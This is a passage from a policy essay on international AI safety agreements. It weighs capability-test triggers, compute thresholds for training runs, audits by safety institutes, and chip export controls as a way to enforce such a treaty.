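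The tests are the weak point. *International Agreements on AI Safety* calls the evaluation of AI models an immature science. Small changes in how a tester words a question can greatly change the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

A positive test result can also be ambiguous. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably wouldn't help much in making a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may not help either. He suggests starting from a result that would convince nearly everyone and working backwards to a practical test. One example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts do the laboratory work. Such a trial would give diplomats a much firmer trigger than a score on a written test, but it would be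 slow, expensive and possibly dangerous.

Even a good test does not ensure that states will keep their promise. In 1964 the whaling countries refused to cut the Antarctic catch as far as the scientists advised, although their commission had said it would follow the advice. States would be tempted to break a promise tied to an AI trigger in the same way. The country whose company had just built the most capable model would have the most to lose from a pause and the best access to the evidence it wanted to dispute. An independent body would therefore need to run the tests, and the treaty would have to specify the response in enough detail that governments could not reopen the negotiation after each result.

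### A treaty based on computing power

A limit on the computing power used to train a model is easier to check than a limit on what the model can do. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies supply, so inspectors can count the chips without having to determine the model's abilities. Models trained with more computing power also tend to be more capable, although this is an observed pattern that may not always hold.

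The difficulty is deciding how much computation to allow for training a model. Miotti and Wasil's draft of an international agreement sets the limit at 10²¹ operations, while a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI sets it at 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times as high. By most estimates, companies have already trained models above all the proposed limits. Some proposals set more than one limit. The researcher Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ operations, and would allow no one to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

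Any fixed threshold would become outdated as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power, or to improve models after the initial training. Miotti and Wasil want states to review the threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study the use of computing power in regulation, think it may need revising every couple of months. States would find it hard to negotiate that often, so they would probably have to let a technical body change the threshold.

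A computing threshold differs from the threshold in Barrett's model. A state that narrowly exceeded 10²⁵ operations would not expect a disaster to follow, so the danger itself would not deter it. The climate negotiators' two-degree target had the same weakness. A precise number in a treaty makes violations easier to detect but does not reduce uncertainty about where the danger begins.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends that models above a computing threshold undergo audits by an international network of AI safety institutes, which could order a pause if they found the risk unacceptable. This is more sensible than relying on either the threshold or audits alone, because inspectors would know which models to examine and could base any pause on the results. Companies could keep building large models that passed. But governments would have to let outsiders stop their leading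 companies on the basis of contested judgements.

Any of these kinds of treaty would need its own way to keep states in. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend incentives that do not depend on fear of the catastrophe, such as the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, which made it costly for a country to stay out once most others had joined. The closest equivalent for AI would be to deny advanced chips to countries outside the treaty. The United States and its allies control most of the supply, so the threat could pressure China and smaller states but would have little effect on the United States itself.
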